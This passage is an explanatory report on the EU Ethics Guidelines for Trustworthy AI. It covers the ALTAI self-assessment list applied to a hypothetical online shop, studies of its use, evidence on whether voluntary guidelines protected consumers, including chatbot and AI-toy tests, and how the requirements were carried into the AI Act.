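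One of the list's questions on accuracy is whether the company monitors and documents the system's performance. The software company sends the shop a monthly accuracy figure, which is 98 per cent. Suppose the assistant gives 50,000 answers a month, so that 1,000 are wrong. If 400 of those mistakes are among the 500 answers about returning sale items, the assistant is wrong four times out of five on a subject where a mistake costs customers money. According to a footnote in ALTAI, accuracy may be the wrong measure for some uses. The shop starts to check a sample of answers on each topic. Until the results on returns improve, the assistant replies to those questions with the text of the written policy.

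Another question is whether the company can tell when a change to the system is big enough to need a new safety review. Here the team discovers that the software company replaced the underlying language model in March without telling anyone, so the shop's January tests covered a system that is no longer in use. The shop renegotiates the contract to get two weeks' notice of any new model, and reruns its test questions before customers see the new version.

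One of the privacy questions covers data that the system generates. The shop's lawyer had listed names, addresses and orders, but not the software's guess that a customer is pregnant. The team finds the guess in the customer's profile, where the instalment score can use it. The shop stops the software from making guesses about health and pregnancy, deletes the existing ones, and limits the score to payment records.

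One question on the assessment list is whether the shop can trace which data led to a particular decision. It can't, because it keeps only the final score. When a man complains that he has no unpaid debts, nobody can see that the system matched him with a debtor by name alone. The shop starts storing the records behind each score. Once staff can see the faulty match, they can fix the problem by counting a debt against a customer only if the date of birth and an address also match.

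The fairness section includes the question "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" The shop had assumed that one cut-off score for everybody was fair. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 applicants who would pay on time, and that the cut-off refuses 50 of them in one district and 150 in the other. Good customers in the second district are then three times as likely to be refused, even though the same rule applies to everyone. The shop cannot see this in its records, because people it refuses never get the chance to pay. So it accepts a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and tracks who pays. It then removes postcodes from the score and compares the districts again.

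Finally, the list has a question on "redress by design", which the glossary explains as planning from the start how to detect and correct wrong decisions, including those made by a system that works perfectly. The shop's complaints go to a general inbox, and the staff who read it cannot change a score. The shop adds a button to the refusal notice that sends the case to an employee who can overrule the system, and it holds the order at the same price until she decides.

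A less conscientious team could have truthfully answered "yes" to several of these questions. For example, the shop read the supplier's monthly accuracy figure, which could count as monitoring accuracy. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* argues that a yes or no is not enough in hospitals either, and that designers should justify choosing one safeguard over another.

### What happened when people used it

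The published test closest to ordinary shopping is Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026), *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, which studied a Norwegian website where consumers buy and sell used goods. The website uses an AI system bought from a supplier to recommend products based on browsing, past purchases and demographic characteristics. Three researchers with expertise in human-computer interaction, AI and data protection practised on one section and discussed how to read the questions, then each completed the web tool separately. Two senior employees of the company filled it in together.

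The three researchers and the company gave very different scores. On transparency, one researcher gave 0, the other two gave about 3, and the company gave itself about 4. Fairness scores ranged from 0 to roughly 3. The four came closest to agreeing on technical robustness, which they all scored low. The company gave itself only 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements, so it was not simply flattering itself, though low scores could do it little harm in an anonymous study.

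Part of the problem was that nobody knew enough about the system. The company's technical lead explained that it had bought standard products and had not developed a model. The researchers chose to work without the supplier's confidential documents because most buyers have to. The tool has no "don't know" option, so everyone guessed. Tokas and colleagues also think that assessors would disagree about fairness even with full information, because they hold different values, but the study cannot separate the effect of values from that of missing information. The company called the method thorough but found the exercise "very little useful" for judging its recommender. Some of the advice made no sense for a shopping website, such as installing a stop button.

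This is one case, and the researchers warn against generalising from the scores. But the online shop is in the same position, because several of its most useful answers, such as the one on the change of model, depended on facts that only its supplier had.

Rajamäki and colleagues tried the tool on three health projects for people over 60, including a smart mirror with a fall sensor and exercise software that tracks movements through a camera. One leader from each project filled in the questionnaire, and participants then discussed the results in workshops. They found the tool easy to use but its recommendations long, repetitive and hard to apply, with 43 on fairness alone.

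Low scores also did not always lead to recommendations. Technical robustness scored lowest overall, yet two of the three projects received no recommendation on it. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a study of an industrial system, the two requirements with lower scores likewise produced no recommendations. This may be because the red self-ratings and the blue questions serve different purposes, but outsiders cannot be sure because the developers have not published how answers become scores. A manager who sees a low score and no recommendation will have trouble knowing what to do next.

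In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) report a better experience applying the list to a driver-assistance system they were still developing. Most of the list applied, although they could disregard some parts on human agency and transparency. They had full access to the system, which fits the view of Tokas and colleagues that the list works best for the people who build a system. They still asked for redundant questions to be removed, which the Expert Group had already tried to do after the trial.

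None of these studies measured whether the people on the receiving end were any better off afterwards.

### Where the method breaks

The assessment list has no pass mark, so a company gets seven scores, one for each requirement, and decides for itself whether they are good enough. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes such a decision about a program that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. The developers' lowest marks were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. They added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy, wrote in general terms about reducing environmental harm, and judged that the other five requirements needed no further changes. This may well have been right, but the tool would also have allowed a team with marks of 1.5 to reach the same conclusion.

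The marks also don't reflect what is at stake. Radclyffe and colleagues compare software that allocates aeroplane seats with software that controls the flight. The two need different levels of care. The shop would answer the same questions, giving each the same weight, for its scarf recommendations and its credit refusals.

No outsider checks the answers. The Expert Group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and it accepts no liability for the results. Companies may pick the questions they consider relevant to their system, so the shop could leave out the ones about manipulation. Radclyffe and colleagues object that people do not normally assess their own work in testing and auditing.

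The scores and recommendations go only to the company, which has no duty to publish them. A customer who is refused credit cannot find out whether the shop rated its own credit-scoring system 1 for fairness.

The list treats consumers mostly as people whom the company might consult. It has questions on whether the company asked affected groups about its definition of fairness and whether customers can report risks. On wider participation, the question is only whether the company considered a way of involving as many stakeholders as possible, so a company that considered one and rejected it can still answer yes.

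And a bad result has no consequence. The shop may launch the assistant the next morning without correcting anything.

### The case for self-assessment, and how to repair it

Radclyffe and colleagues still call ALTAI a great step in the right direction. Companies often publish principles and do nothing more, but the list makes them examine their procedures and gives them a starting point. It is cheap and simple, so a small firm that cannot afford an auditor can use it. They also argue that it protects a company's reputation, because after a failure, a firm with a low score can say that it knew about the weakness and was working on it. That may calm investors, but it is a poor answer to a customer who was refused credit by a system the firm knew was weak.

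Keeping the answers private also has advantages. The shop's team expected nobody outside to read its answers, so it wrote down that its reminders exploited customers' habits. If it had to publish, it would have good reason to choose softer words and higher marks. According to Radclyffe and colleagues, a start-up's low scores may be reasonable for its size and still look bad in public. The disadvantage of privacy is that customers have to trust that somebody acted on the answers.

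Some proposed changes would keep self-assessment but make it more precise. Tokas and colleagues want the tool to let people record how sure they are of an answer, link each recommendation to the answers behind it, and adapt the questions to companies that buy their AI. These changes would help the online shop and don't look difficult. Borg and colleagues propose versions for different industries and different stages of a system's life. Rajamäki and colleagues replaced the tool's advice with a list of about fifty recommendations. The list is easier to read, but one of them, "to implement fair AI systems", is no more concrete than the advice it replaced.

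*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* proposes a more demanding check, a table that pairs the requirements with evidence a developer should be able to produce. For human oversight, the evidence includes controls for overruling the system and a written policy for passing on difficult cases. The shop would then have to show the button on its refusal notice and perhaps the number of refusals its staff had reversed, and it would have difficulty explaining a log with no reversals.

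Evidence protects customers only if someone other than the shop looks at it. Radclyffe and colleagues therefore want independent auditors, and ratings that compare a company with its peers, much like car safety ratings. They also want public bodies to use ALTAI for their own AI projects. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) similarly called for the AI Act, then still a proposal, to include verifiable criteria and stronger safeguards wherever a company carries out the check itself.

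## Evidence on whether the voluntary Guidelines reduced risk to consumers

There is little evidence on whether companies' voluntary use of the Guidelines made consumers safer. Researchers have interviewed people in industry, tested whether a code of ethics changes programmers' decisions, and measured how well AI products perform. None of this work compares the harm consumers suffered with the harm they would have suffered without the Guidelines.

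### What would count as evidence

The Guidelines protect a customer directly only if a company knows about them, uses them and changes its product as a result, and the change spares the customer some harm. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. For example, an online shop could move its stock reminders to midday and find that customers buy just as much on impulse.

A good study would also have to estimate what would have happened without ALTAI. Suppose that shops using ALTAI wrongly refused 400 of every 10,000 instalment applications in 2020 and 250 in 2022, while similar shops that did not use it went from 400 to 300 because scoring software had improved. ALTAI would then account for only about 50 of the 150 fewer wrongful refusals per 10,000. Even 50 may be too high, since shops that volunteer for self-assessment are probably more careful than the rest.

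New laws make it harder to isolate the effect of the Guidelines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since May 2018, less than a year before the Guidelines came out, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. A shop that started explaining its credit refusals in 2021 may have been complying with the GDPR or preparing for the AI Act rather than following the Guidelines.

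Researchers could avoid this problem by taking 200 shops that want help with ALTAI, helping 100 of them chosen at random, and counting the wrongful refusals in both groups a year later. Both groups would face the same laws and be equally interested in self-assessment. Persuading the shops to share their records would be the hardest part.

### What companies report

The organisations that tried the assessment list in 2019 may not have kept using it, and they were a tiny fraction of the EU's millions of companies.

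McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, examined industry practice several years later. They held one-hour interviews with 15 people in Ireland and the UK, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks. The interviewees' employers ranged from a firm with at most 50 staff to one with more than 100,000, and all used AI in their core business.

Thirteen of the 15 described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks, and 13 named the difficulty of explaining AI models as a key challenge. Six reported a lack of systematic testing for bias, and six saw a conflict between fairness and profit. Ten spoke of having to take a third party's compliance on "blind faith", as the online shop does when its software supplier sends only a monthly accuracy figure.

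Eight participants complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI. ALTAI had been available since 2020 but had not met their needs, perhaps because they had not heard of it or had tried it and found it inadequate.

These numbers don't measure what share of companies use the Guidelines. McCormack and colleagues used the seven requirements to sort the answers, and they chose the Guidelines partly for their "existing adoption, familiarity and implementation experience". That was a reason for the study's design, not a finding. Fifteen people from the researchers' networks are too few to represent an industry, though they are enough to show what kinds of obstacles exist.

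Time and money seem to be among the main obstacles, since a voluntary checklist takes time that developers are short of. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, 14 of the 22 respondents who prioritized market deadlines said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who prioritized investors' expectations. Developers who put quality first reported significantly less interference. The groups are small and the developers were judging their own workplaces, but the result fits what the interviewees said about haste.

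Seven of McCormack's interviewees thought that fines or orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat to keep companies compliant, although five worried that fines were too low or not effective enough.

Some academics have reached a more sweeping conclusion. Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, call the gap between guidelines for responsible AI and their implementation "huge". *AI tools as trustworthy public interest technologies under recent EU legislative instruments*, a Maastricht University commentary on a 2022 seminar, says that the Ethics Guidelines in particular have less influence because of the distance between their principles and what regulators and developers do. This is plausible, but companies might fall far short of the Guidelines and still behave better than they would have without them.

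### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

Voluntary guidelines work only if reading about ethical duties changes people's decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this the year before the Guidelines appeared, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society.

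The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer and responded to 11 dilemmas, most of which came from real questions on a programmers' forum. For each dilemma, they picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers showed the ACM code to about half the participants and told the others only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards.

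The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or for professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could download data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Of the 49 professionals who had the code, 41 chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 who did not have it (84 per cent of each group). In a dilemma about honesty to a customer, about half the professionals chose the first of the two actions, whether they had the code (25 of 49) or not (27 of 56).

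With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect, such as a code moving one person in ten to the better choice. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to that message. Participants were answering a questionnaire, without the pressure of a manager waiting for the product.

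A more encouraging result came from a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed some diesel cars to reduce their emissions only when they detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards said they would build such software, while the other students were more willing to. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about real consequences may influence developers, but students who follow the news may also be more cautious to begin with.

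McNamara and colleagues cite several studies outside software that found fewer unethical decisions where a code existed, and others that found no effect. According to *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), several further studies support the view that ethical guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions.

The ACM code is a set of general principles, so the experiment is better evidence about the Guidelines' four principles than about ALTAI. A general duty to avoid harm does not lead anyone at the shop to check the reminder schedule, but an ALTAI question about manipulation might, if the team decides it applies.

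### How chatbots perform

Product tests and customer polls show how far today's chatbots meet the Guidelines' aims on accuracy, transparency and access to a human, but not how much the Guidelines contributed, because nobody can test the chatbots that would exist without the Guidelines.

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included clear warnings to seek professional advice. Out of 100, Meta AI scored 55, ChatGPT 64, Copilot 68, Gemini 69, Google's AI summaries 70 and Perplexity 71.

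Some of the errors could have cost people money. The testers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing £25,000 without correcting the figure. Copilot gave the false answer that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. When asked about claiming back tax, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the free government service alongside companies that charge high fees.

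The developers have since released newer models, but reports from 2026 also describe many errors. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity got 86 per cent of shopping questions wrong. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported that major AI models failed on 57 per cent of financial questions. These figures do not mean that chatbots got worse after the Which? test, because an error rate depends on how hard the questions are and how strictly the testers mark, and a Which? score of 64 is an average of several qualities, not a share of correct answers.

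The choice of questions matters in the health tests. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, using prompts they had designed to push the models towards misinformation (BMJ Future Health, 2026). *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) appears to describe the same test and reports that a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". An ordinary user asking neutral questions would probably see fewer, but people who have already come across a false claim about vaccines may well ask the kind of question the researchers did.

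The most direct evidence about customer service in the EU comes from the Netherlands. Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026) covers a poll of more than 10,000 people by the Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, in which almost 90 per cent disliked customer-service chatbots. Of those who had used one, seven in ten got no answer to their question, and many then found it difficult or impossible to reach an employee. Panel members may remember failures better than successes, but even half that failure rate would be poor.

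A shop could leave most of these customers with the chatbot and still claim to comply with the Guidelines' narrow provision on human alternatives. Dutch law is stricter in one respect, because since May 2022 it has required companies to put an email address and telephone number in a logical, easy-to-find place on their websites. The Consumentenbond says many companies do not do this, so a binding rule has not been enough either.

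### AI toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested toys with built-in chatbots two years in a row, which allows something close to a before-and-after comparison. In 2025 it found that some would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth and had few parental controls, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). It tested seven toys for its 2026 report, described in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

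One of the toys, a $99 teddy bear called Kumma made by FoloToy, had improved. In 2025 it held long conversations about sex and told testers where to find knives and matches. FoloToy suspended sales for a time, and in 2026 the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, failed both times. After the 2025 test, the company announced a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later the bunny still gave sexually explicit answers and also told testers where to look for knives, bleach and plastic bags.

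Both companies received bad publicity, and only one fixed the problem. Bad publicity can therefore lead a company to change a product without any new law, but parents cannot count on it. The tests do not show whether either company had read the Guidelines.

The faults fall under several of the seven requirements. The safety filters of the bunny and of a $120 panda became less reliable as conversations went on, which is a failure of robustness. A maker that tested only short exchanges would have missed it. On privacy, the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, unexpectedly photographed a researcher even in a "Minor Mode" that the company says prevents new photos.

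It is also unclear who is responsible for safety. PIRG's lead researcher, R.J. Cross, complained that some AI companies say their chatbots are not for children but let toy makers use them and leave safety to the toy makers. A coalition of more than 155 child safety groups and experts gave the example of a plush bunny for ages three and up that could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13.

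The problem extends beyond the United States to the UK, where Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing.

Other researchers looked at emotional effects, which had also concerned the Expert Group. In January 2026 the American non-profit Common Sense Media rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after testing three of them. Its *AI Toys* (2026) lists design features that create emotional attachment as one of the reasons.

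A University of Cambridge team found more mixed results in a year of research on AI toys and children under five. According to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), the toys could support language development, but they misunderstood children, performed poorly in pretend play and reacted inappropriately to emotions. The team observed only 14 children with their parents, too few to show how often these problems occur or whether they cause lasting harm.

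### Benchmarks built on the requirements

COMPL-AI is a set of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) for language models, organised around the Guidelines' seven requirements. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) explains that COMPL-AI's developers grouped the legal duties in the AI Act under these requirements, turned the duties into technical criteria and chose tests for each. They ran about 27 benchmarks on 12 leading models, and none of the models fully met the criteria.

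These results are from 2024, and companies have since replaced those models with much more capable ones. COMPL-AI is also not an official test. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) states that nobody should treat its results as legally binding, and it reports serious shortcomings in the existing benchmarks as well as in the models.

The suite sets no technical criterion under human agency. This is understandable, because whether an employee can overrule a refused instalment application depends on how the shop organises its work, which tests of the language model can't reveal. The same is true of the late-night reminders, so a model could pass every benchmark and still help a shop exploit its customers.

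Benchmarks are more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a model gives different answers about people from different groups. If researchers ran the same tests on every new model, they could track progress on bias or robustness from year to year. They would still need to separate the influence of the Guidelines from that of commercial pressure and technical progress.

### Why trust is a poor measure of safety

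Surveys of consumers are easier to find than measurements of harm. *Protecting consumers from the risks of AI* (BEUC, 2022) reports that most people in BEUC's consumer survey feared AI would manipulate their decisions and lead to further abuse of their personal data. More than half had little trust in the authorities to control AI effectively.

British consumers seemed more relaxed in the survey that Which? commissioned alongside its product test. Of 4,189 adults, 51 per cent used AI to search for information online. Among those users, 47 per cent trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65 per cent among frequent users. The difference between the two surveys is not evidence that AI had become safer, because BEUC and Which? asked different people different questions. BEUC asked about fears of manipulation and about public authorities, while Which? asked whether people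 believed what they read.

Even identical surveys would not settle the matter. ChatGPT was the most popular tool in the Which? survey but scored second lowest in the test. Frequent users may trust AI more because it has worked well for them, because people who had a bad experience have stopped using it, or because many errors go unnoticed. The customer who kept an unwanted coat because the shop's assistant misinformed her may never learn that she could have returned it, and she might well tell a pollster that she trusts the assistant.

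A more suspicious customer would check the returns page and get her money back. Distrust protects people in such cases, so trust and harm could fall together. Distrust can also hurt them, since someone who refuses to use a reliable assistant may miss out on a right or a better price. Consumers are best off when their trust matches a system's reliability. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test the system as well as question its users.

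Worry does not always make people careful. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 parents for BSI, the British standards body, 75 per cent worried that internet-connected AI toys would expose their child to unwanted content or data risks. Yet 54 per cent said they were likely to let their child play with an AI toy unsupervised.

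## How the requirements became binding rules in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It binds providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. In the online shop example, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. Most of the Guidelines' seven requirements have some counterpart in the Act, but the main duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

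### From the Guidelines to the Act

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 drew on feedback from the trial of the assessment list. According to that feedback, existing laws already reflected several of the seven requirements, but in many sectors no specific rule covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. For example, data protection law already limited what the shop could do with the guess that a customer was pregnant, but no general rule required the software company to design its instalment score so that someone could later trace a refusal.

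The Commission suggested binding requirements on training data, records, information, robustness, accuracy and human oversight, but only for high-risk AI. A system would generally count as high-risk only if a company used it in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way that made such risks likely. Software that schedules hospital appointments would normally meet only the first condition. The instalment score would probably not have counted as high-risk, because retail was not an obvious high-risk sector, though the Commission left room to add uses that affect consumer rights.

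On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. For systems that are not part of a regulated product, the proposal replaced the sector test with a list of uses that included credit scoring. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission described the requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines". Mökander and colleagues, one of whom had sat on the Expert Group, saw the proposal as a natural continuation of the EU's earlier work on AI.

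The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022, and the Parliament followed in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. They reached a compromise in December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024. In Recital 7, part of the Act's introductory explanations, they wrote that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account.

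### Why the main duties cover only high-risk systems

The Guidelines apply to every AI system, from credit scores to scarf recommendations. The Commission considered a law with the same reach. In the impact assessment that accompanied its proposal, it compared five options:

- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI;
- separate rules for particular sectors or problems;
- one law with requirements for high-risk systems;
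- the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems;
- one law with requirements for all AI systems.

The Commission chose a law for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest, largely because of cost. It estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's price. If a small shop's €10,000 recommendation tool had to bear the same costs, its price could double. The Commission expected the requirements to affect no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications.

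The largest change between the Guidelines and the Act was that requirements such as accuracy became binding only for high-risk systems. The instalment score is likely the shop's only high-risk AI. The shop's assistant must disclose that it is an AI system, and the Act bans some forms of manipulation, but no article obliges anyone to check whether the assistant answers questions about returns correctly. The Guidelines' accuracy requirement applied to the assistant too.

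### Seven requirements, seven articles

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15, and providers must meet them before selling a system. They apply to credit scoring from December 2027. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes these duties as closely aligned with the Guidelines. Most of the technical content does match the Guidelines, but much of what they recommended for customers is outside these articles or missing.

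| Requirement in the Guidelines | Duty for high-risk systems | Left to other rules or to voluntary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Staff can understand, overrule and stop the system (Article 14) | The customer's own choices |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Risks other than those to health, safety and fundamental rights |
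| Privacy and data governance | Quality of the data (10) | Privacy itself, mainly under the GDPR |
| Transparency | Documentation (11), logs (12), information for deployers (13) | Disclosure and explanations to customers |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias (10) | Diverse teams, consultation of the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None in these articles | Nearly all of it |
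| Accountability | Documentation (11) and logs (12) | Compensation and most other redress |

Under Article 9, the software company has to run a risk management system for as long as the instalment score is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and review the result when customers' use produces new data. It must also test the score against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, whereas ALTAI users could decide whether their test results were good enough after seeing them.

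The relevant risks are those to health, safety or fundamental rights. A customer's financial loss is not listed. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an article on consumer protection, but it sets a requirement for EU policies, and a provider could reasonably doubt that it makes every overcharge a fundamental rights risk.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on sale. Small and medium-sized companies may provide it in a simplified form, and the July 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which should help when a shop refuses a man credit because it has confused him with a debtor of the same name. However, Article 12 sets the minimum content of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where the log must include the database searched and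 the input that led to a match. A customer disputing a credit refusal would need much the same record, but the article does not expressly entitle him to it.

Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the shop to interpret its output, and the instructions must include its level of accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. This should help with the questions that ALTAI users could not answer without their supplier. Article 13 gives the customer nothing directly. Other parts of the Act contain the duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to explain certain decisions to them.

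Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which correspond to the fallback plan in the Guidelines. It sets no minimum accuracy, so a credit-scoring system that wrongly rejects 3 per cent of creditworthy applicants may or may not comply, depending on what accuracy is appropriate for its purpose.

### Human oversight, from advice to design rule

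The Guidelines suggested that a human in command could take "the decision not to use an AI system in a particular situation" or make sure staff could override it. In the European Commission's text of Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" it, and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The wording is similar, but Article 14 requires providers to build in what the Guidelines gave as an example of good practice.

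The stop button also came from the assessment list, which recommended one even for a website's shopping suggestions. The Act requires one only for high-risk systems and only "as appropriate and proportionate", which should spare companies such absurd cases. But a provider could also use those words to argue that an awkward safeguard is disproportionate.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable employees to remain aware of the tendency to accept whatever the computer suggests, which the Act calls automation bias. The provider cannot make them act on that awareness. An employee who knows about automation bias but has two minutes for each complaint will probably still confirm most of the refusals the computer suggests.

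What she can do about a mistake also depends on her employer, which the first version of the law largely overlooked. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a study of public services, criticised the proposal for putting little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities. Holistic AI, a company that sells compliance services, compared the two texts and noted that the adopted Act goes further. Under Article 26(2), deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The shop could therefore no longer leave complaints about refusals to staff who cannot change a score.

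Under the AI Act, a lender could still refuse individual credit applications without a human in the loop. The Act requires people to check individual results only for remote biometric identification, where in most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For credit decisions, human oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, which is roughly what the Guidelines advised.

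The AI Act largely leaves out the agency half of the requirement, which concerned the customer's own choices. Article 14 strengthens the position of the shop's employee, and the customer benefits only if the employee uses her powers well. The Act's ban on the most harmful manipulation protects customers' choices to some extent, but it is far narrower than a general requirement to respect them.

### Bias, from removal to mitigation

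The Guidelines called for companies to remove "identifiable and discriminatory bias" during data collection, where possible. The 2021 proposal required only an "examination in view of possible biases", so a provider could have found a bias and left it in place. The final Article 10 also requires appropriate measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases found. Mitigating a bias is a weaker requirement than removing it, but a bias that reflects real income differences between districts may be impossible to remove without making the score useless.

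The negotiators also narrowed the duty. In the European Commission's text of Article 10, it covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. If postcodes stand in for ethnicity in the instalment score, the software company has to address that bias, since EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in access to goods and services. Customers who get worse terms because they are poor have a harder case. They could point to the Charter, which prohibits discrimination based on property, but they would have to show that the score is likely to have a negative impact on their right to non-discrimination.

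The final Act also softened the data quality requirement. The proposal required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large data set is free of errors, so every provider that used one would have broken the law. The final version requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. This is more realistic, but it makes it much harder for an authority to prove that a provider has failed to comply.

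Article 10 puts special emphasis on systems whose results influence their own future data, such as the instalment score. The shop has no payment records for the applicants it refuses, so if it refuses many from one district, next year's score will be trained on data in which hardly anyone from there appears as a reliable customer.

Finding ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which data protection law severely restricts. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. A company may use the data only if no other data would suffice, nobody may pass them on, and the company must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The shop could therefore test its own instalment score, and even its recommendations,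 for ethnic bias. It does not have to test the recommendations, because the amendment expressly creates no such obligation for systems that are not high-risk.

Like the Guidelines, the Act sets no numerical limit on the gap between groups. The software company must choose its own limit before it runs its tests.

### What stayed voluntary

Societal and environmental well-being did worst of the seven requirements. Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Act's aims, but Articles 9 to 15 contain no duty to limit a system's energy use. The Commission must request standards on the use of energy and other resources, and makers of general-purpose models must document the models' energy consumption. SDIA, an organisation that campaigns for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the list of companies' obligations meagre. The loss of the Guidelines' warning about systems that imitate social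 contact is more relevant to consumers. A company that sells a companion chatbot has no general duty under Articles 9 to 15 to watch for users who become dependent on it.

The Act also has no general duty to recruit diverse teams or consult the people a system affects. These were among the vaguest items in the Guidelines, and an authority would have found them difficult to enforce. The Act does cover accessibility, by requiring providers of high-risk systems to comply with the EU's existing accessibility laws.

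### The Parliament's attempt to cover every system

In June 2023 the European Parliament tried to restore the Guidelines' wider reach. Its version of the Act added Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems", which required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles. These were the Guidelines' requirements under nearly the same names, except for accountability, which Parliament left out.

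The Parliament's article was weaker than its title suggested. For high-risk systems, a company would have complied with the principles by meeting the detailed requirements. For other systems, it could have relied on standards, codes of conduct and the disclosure rules, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". An authority would probably have struggled to fine the shop for a wrong answer about returns, because the article required only best efforts and ruled out new obligations. However, it would have made the Commission include the principles in its requests for standards. A court might also have given "best efforts" some meaning, because the words were in an article.

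The negotiators removed Article 4a in the final compromise and moved its content to an introductory recital, which became Recital 27. The definitions are almost the same, but the recital says AI systems "are" developed and used in a certain way, where the Parliament had written "shall be". It lists all seven requirements but does not define accountability, which had been missing from Article 4a. It also calls them "seven non-binding ethical principles", although the Expert Group had called them requirements and used "principles" only for the four more general ideas behind them.

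The AI Act also defines fairness more narrowly than the Guidelines did. Under Recital 27, AI systems should avoid discriminatory impacts and unfair biases "that are prohibited by Union or national law". The Expert Group had wanted companies to go beyond the law, but a company that avoids only prohibited discrimination does no more than the law already required.

Since July 2026 the Act has had a new Article 4a, which contains the rules on using sensitive data to correct bias and is unrelated to the Parliament's Article 4a.

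One general duty applies to companies whatever the risk of their system. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus on AI reduced this to taking measures that support the development of AI literacy, and added that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The shop must therefore do something to help its complaints staff understand the assistant, though a short course might be enough.

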